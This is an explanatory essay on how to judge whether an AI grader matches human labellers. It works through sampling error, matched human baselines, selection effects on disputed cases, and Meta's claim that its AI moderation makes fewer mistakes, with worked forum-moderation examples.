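In a validation study, people and an AI grader label the same sample of cases. *EUDAIMONIA* contains a typical one. Its benchmark tests chatbots against a written code of conduct that, among other things, forbids them to flatter users or claim to have hobbies. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, judges whether each reply violates a given requirement. On 90 cases, this grader agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). These similar rates do not by themselves show that the grader is almost as good as a person.

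### What 90 cases can show

The grader's 86.7% is 78 of 90 cases and the annotators' 88.9% is 80 of 90, so the gap is only two cases. The sampling error is much larger, with a 95% interval of 78% to 92% for the grader and 81% to 94% for the annotators. If the two figures came from separate samples, each sample would need about 1,700 cases to bring the margin of error on the gap down to the size of the gap itself.

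A grader could also score higher than the annotators' 88.9%. If the annotators are interchangeable, the best possible score against one of them is between 88.9% and about 94%, so this grader could be seven points short of it.

The 90 cases are also split across nine requirements, an average of ten each. It is easy to check whether a chatbot claimed to have a body, but harder to judge whether it deferred too much to a user's questionable belief. A grader could be reliable on the first requirement and poor on the second, and readers could not tell this from the combined figure.

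The direction of the grader's errors matters too, because the benchmark publishes violation rates. The best of the 26 chatbots, Grok 4.7, was reported to violate 13.8% of the requirements it was checked against, which is about the same as the grader's 13.3% rate of disagreement with the annotators. If the grader wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies and misses 10% of violations, Grok's true violation rate would be about 5%. If it instead misses 20% of violations and never flags an acceptable reply, the true rate would be about 17%.

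The ranking of the chatbots is more reliable than their violation rates. It hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the grader (rank correlations were at least 0.96). But if all three graders label warm replies as flattery too often, they could produce the same ranking while overstating every chatbot's violation rate.

The value of the annotators' labels depends on who the annotators were. Psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners advised on the code, and people with that background might be good judges of whether a comforting reply presents the chatbot as a replacement for human company. If the annotators were students or colleagues who had only read the definitions, the result would be useful for showing that the grader applies the definitions much as they do, but it wouldn't show that the grader agrees with experts.

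The benchmark can also miss violations because of how it selects cases. It checks a requirement for a user message only if Claude Opus 4.6 found that at least one of three older chatbots had violated it. If Claude overlooks a subtle kind of flattery, the benchmark never checks for flattery on messages that provoke only that kind, so a validation sample drawn from the benchmark could not reveal the problem.

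### Matching people who disagree

A grader can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other and still be unreliable. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a position when a user attacks the basis for holding any position. In one example, the user cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a commitment to avoiding harm is only a story told after the fact. The grader, GPT-4o, compared each reply with the one the same chatbot gave without the argument, and decided whether the chatbot had held its position, partly given way or fully given way.

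Two people labelled the same 30 replies for whether the chatbot had held its position. They agreed on 70% of them (kappa 0.395). On those 30 replies, the grader's kappa with the people was between 0.405 and 0.469. On the full validation set of 152 replies, the grader agreed with people 77.6% of the time (kappa 0.514).

Au and Noronha conclude that the grader's errors come mainly from ambiguity near the boundary rather than from a systematic failure. Their data give this some support. The two people disagreed about whether the chatbot had held its position on nine of the 30 replies, and seven of those disagreements were between holding and partly giving way. But different thresholds or hasty reading would also produce disagreements near the boundary. The sample is also so small that the true rate of agreement between people could be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

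If every case has a correct answer and the labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 70% agreement means that each labeller is right about 82% of the time. The same is true of a grader that agrees with the labellers as often as they agree with each other. Under the same assumptions, the *EUDAIMONIA* annotators would be right about 94% of the time. A grader that is "as good as a person" could therefore be wrong in one verdict in 17 in the *EUDAIMONIA* study and nearly one in five in the other.

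### A fair human comparison

Even when the samples are large, testers often set an easier target for the grader than they set for the people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* measures how much this matters for three tasks in which people rated software on a numerical scale. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change), and nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The paper compares the best AI grader from each original study with the people in three ways.

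The raw gap is the difference between how well people agree with each other and how well the grader agrees with their pooled label, here the median rating. The matched gap replaces the agreement between people with a matched human baseline, here a held-out person's agreement with the median of the others. The third method uses no pooled label, but treats the grader as an extra rater and compares its average agreement with each person to the average agreement between two people.

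The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the ratings:

| What people rated | People with each other | Grader with pooled label | Held-out person with the others | Grader with one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary of Java code covers the content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| How well a commit message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| How well a commit message says why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
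| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The grader is slightly worse than a person at judging whether a commit message explains the reason for a change. It scores 0.75, while a held-out person scores 0.78 against the same kind of target. The grader also agrees with individual people slightly less than they agree with each other. The raw gap favors the grader because it uses a score of 0.69 for people, which was measured against a different kind of target.

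The study that introduced the commit-message ratings found that GPT-4's correlation with the average of six people was close to the correlations between pairs of people, and cited this as evidence of comparable performance. The matched baseline shows why that conclusion doesn't follow, although it was nearly right for this rating.

Across nine comparisons, which cover every rating and treat Java and Python summaries separately, people did better than the original graders by both the matched gap and the extra-rater method. Their lead by the extra-rater method was statistically significant in every comparison except readability. The baseline is still not perfectly matched, because the grader is compared with the median of all the people, while a held-out person is compared with the median of one fewer. The baseline also helps little when there are only three people, because the median of the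 other two hardly smooths out their individual errors.

### Disputed cases and how they were chosen

An overall agreement figure can also hide that a grader does well on some kinds of cases and badly on others. In *Beyond Correlation* (2025), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues recommended reporting a grader's agreement separately for cases with high and low human agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recounts their finding that, on disputed items, a grader can match the majority label more closely than people match each other. Separate results show where a grader departs from the human label, but they don't establish that it judges disputed cases better than people do.

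On the 200 commit messages whose explanations divided people most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, and a held-out person had an alpha of 0.57 with the others. The difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Alpha among the people was only 0.40, so comparing GPT-4 with that figure would overstate its advantage.

On some of the code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still scored higher than a held-out person when the matched baseline was used. On the 68 Python summaries where all three people gave different content ratings, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.41 and a held-out person scored −0.02. The matched baseline doesn't fix this comparison because the ratings used to calculate it were also used to decide which summaries counted as disputed.

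For example, suppose two forum moderators give yes-or-no verdicts on posts, and the forum selects only the posts on which they disagree. Their agreement on these posts is 0% because of how the forum chose them. A third moderator must agree with exactly one of them on every post, and so averages 50% agreement with the two. The third moderator therefore appears far better than the others, even if all three are equally skilled.

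The researchers tested for this effect by putting one person in the grader's place. They used the other two people's ratings to identify the disputed summaries and to produce the baseline and the pooled label. The person appeared to lead by 0.39 on Python summaries and 0.48 on Java summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.30 and 0.26, so its apparent advantage was not evidence that it judged better than people.

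Because six people rated each commit message, the researchers could use a cleaner control. They used three people's ratings to identify disputed messages and the other three's to provide the human baseline and the pooled label. Averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first three, GPT-4's lead at judging explanations was a negligible 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 over individual people, but for that comparison the researchers had chosen the disputed messages using all six people's ratings.

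The same effect favours people on undisputed cases. If a case counts as undisputed only when everyone gives the same rating, people agree perfectly on those cases by definition. When a held-out person's ratings were not used to decide which commit messages were undisputed, that person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. But for readability, the grader's deficit on the clearest cases shrank from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

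Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) also fell below the matched human baseline overall on every rating, and none was consistently better than the older graders. The main exception among the newer methods was CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents score the code separately and then negotiate. It reached 0.52 on readability, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person, and its lead was significant in the check where the held-out person's ratings didn't affect which cases counted as disputed. But people agreed so little about readability that being closer to their median may not mean much.

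For testers who need a single score, the researchers propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. A grader gets 0 if it is no closer to people's ratings than random scores based only on how common each rating is, and 1 if it is as close as people are to each other. Cases count for more when people agree much better than random scores would. The disputed explanations made up half of the commit messages but only 17% of the weight, and GPT-4 scored 0.87. Scores can exceed 1 despite the measure's name, and CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability.

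In a forum's own test, this weighting would give harmless posts little weight if 5% of the moderators' verdicts were "remove", because a random scorer would nearly always be right about those posts. Missing a violation that every moderator would remove would count against the grader 19 times as much as removing a post that every moderator would leave up.

All of these results come from ratings of software quality, and none of the raters was applying a written rule to reach a yes-or-no verdict. The effects of pooling and selection are statistical and can occur with any kind of label. The finding that people usually beat the graders may not hold for verdicts on rules, because a clearly worded rule gives a grader more guidance than a request to rate readability from 1 to 5.

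### The alternative annotator test

A tester may want to know whether the grader can do an annotator's job. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test holds out each annotator in turn and checks whether the grader or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators on each case. The grader gets an allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if, with that allowance, it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

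The test scores the held-out person and the grader against the same target, which avoids the main flaw in the raw gap. It also accounts for sampling error, so a grader can't pass merely because the sample was too small to show a difference. With only 90 cases, a grader two points worse than the annotators might fail unless the allowance is large.

A grader can pass and still be worse than the people it is compared with, because the test allows for some deficit. If a forum allows ten points, a grader that is six points worse than its moderators will pass once the sample is large enough. Passing also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since the grader may share the moderators' mistakes.

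### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

In November 2026, Meta told *The Guardian* that its newer AI systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement alongside objections from Meta's employees, who said the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up.

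Meta attributed the figures to its "latest tests", but they were at least five months old. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the same 13% and 10%, citing a *Financial Times* report. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), that report came out on 25 June. Neither Meta's March announcement of the systems nor its enforcement report for the first half of 2026 includes the 13% figure.

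The percentage is relative, so the absolute improvement may be small. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook were correct in mid-2026. Suppose "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and human reviewers remove 100 posts, ten of them wrongly. An AI system with 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more correct removals would wrongly remove 8.7 posts and correctly remove 99. About 92% of its removals would be correct, compared with 90% of the reviewers' removals.

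To interpret the claim properly, a reader would need to know:

- who supplied the correct answers, and whether they had already seen the AI system's verdict or the reviewer's
- which humans the systems outperformed, since contractors working quickly may make more mistakes than policy specialists
- whether each correct answer came from one person or a vote, and whether the reviewers being scored took part in that vote
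- how often the people who supplied the answers agreed, and what happened to arguable posts
- how Meta chose the posts, and from which languages and policy areas
- whether a missed violation counts as a mistake

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) answers some of this in general terms: before deploying a system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If those reviewers supplied the correct answers and ordinary reviewers were the "humans", the 13% would mean that the AI systems are closer to the experienced reviewers than the ordinary ones are. This would be a good reason to use the systems for ordinary reviewers' work, but it would not show that they are better than the experienced reviewers.

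Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates the accuracy of its removals. According to the page, people label a sample of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and they sometimes make mistakes. The 13% may or may not rest on such labels. A sample of removed content could not reveal missed violations, so the claim about finding 10% more of them must rest on other evidence.

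Even a few wrong reference labels could change the result. Suppose that, measured against the reference labels, human reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases and the AI system on 8.7%, and that 3% of the labels are themselves wrong. If everyone's errors are independent of the label errors, the true error rates are about 7.4% for the reviewers and 6.1% for the system. The system then makes about 19% fewer errors than the reviewers, a larger improvement than Meta claims. But if the system repeats every wrong label, its true error rate is 11.7%, higher than the reviewers' rate. The system could share some of the label errors because, according to The Decoder, the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions.

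Meta's reference labels can also shift over time. In late 2025, its estimate of the share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affect how they label the samples. The company also planned to use AI for these estimates in later reports. If it also used AI to help label the reference cases for its tests, the AI systems might partly be graded against their own labels.

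The employees' objections don't necessarily contradict the 13% average, because the AI systems could do much better on some posts than on others. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in every language. If the systems make 25% fewer mistakes than people on the 80% of posts in well-supported languages and 35% more on the rest, they make 13% fewer overall. Results do seem to vary by policy area. In March, Meta (2026) reported that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. If that test was comparable with the later ones, the systems must have done worse than the 13% average in some other areas.

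The employees are not a random sample of observers either, and some have seen colleagues lose their jobs to the systems. They probably hear more about wrong decisions than right ones. Meta also has an interest in the result because the change could save it billions of dollars a year, although it disputes that cost is the reason. Separate results for each language and policy area would help settle the dispute more than another average would.

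The employees also complain that mistakes have become harder to fix because so many of the people who handled them have left. A test that compares first decisions can't measure this. If a smaller share of wrongful removals is reversed, more posts may wrongly stay down even though the systems make fewer mistakes.

### Reading one agreement figure

Suppose the forum announces that its new grader "agrees with our moderators on 89% of posts, while the moderators agree with each other on only 86%". The test used 400 posts that members had reported for harassment. Four moderators judged every post separately, without seeing the grader's verdict.

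| Moderators voting to remove | Posts | Grader removed | Grader left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| 0 | 240 | 6 | 234 |

The experts here are four trained moderators from one forum. They know how the forum applies its rule, but they had the same training and may have learned the same mistakes from it. All the posts had been reported, so the 89% doesn't apply to ordinary posts, most of which are much easier to judge.

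The two figures in the announcement measure agreement with different targets. The 86% is agreement between two individual moderators, while the 89% is the grader's agreement with the majority of three moderators, averaged over the four possible groups of three. The next table compares the grader and a moderator using the same kind of target. In every row except the first, that target is the majority of three moderators, and a moderator is scored against the other three.

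| | A moderator | The grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one other moderator | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Agreement with the majority of three | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| The same, on the 300 posts where all four agreed | 100% | 95% |
| The same, on the 100 posts where they did not | 52.5% | 70% |
| Left up when the majority would remove | 21% | 26% |
| Removed when the majority would leave up | 8% | 6% |

With a matched baseline, the grader's three-point lead shrinks to less than one point. When the forum treats the grader as an extra moderator, the lead disappears. The 95% interval for the grader's 88.8% runs from about 86% to 92%. The more useful interval, for its lead over a moderator, runs from about three points worse to four points better. The forum can say that its grader and a moderator are about equally close to the other moderators, but not that either is closer.

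The two rows that separate agreed from disputed posts are misleading, because the moderators' votes determined which row each post went into. The forum can fix this by using two moderators to sort the posts and the other two for the comparison. The first two disagree on 55 posts, averaged over all the ways of choosing them. On these posts, the other two moderators agree with each other 64% of the time, and the grader agrees with one of them 68% of the time. The grader's lead on disputed posts falls from 17.5 points to less than five, which is well within sampling error for so few posts. On the posts where the first two agree, the figures are 90% for the moderators and 89% for the grader.

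The grader is slightly more lenient than the moderators, although their overall agreement scores are practically the same. Compared with the moderators, it leaves up more of the posts that a majority would remove and removes fewer of the posts that a majority would leave up. A forum that worries most about harassment might therefore prefer another moderator to this grader.

The most useful posts to reread are the nine that all four moderators would remove and the grader left up. They make up 15% of the 60 unanimous removals, but with so few posts the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 26%. Someone who didn't take part in the test should check each of the nine against the text of the harassment rule. Most are probably the grader's mistakes, but in some the moderators may have been enforcing a custom that the rule doesn't mention.
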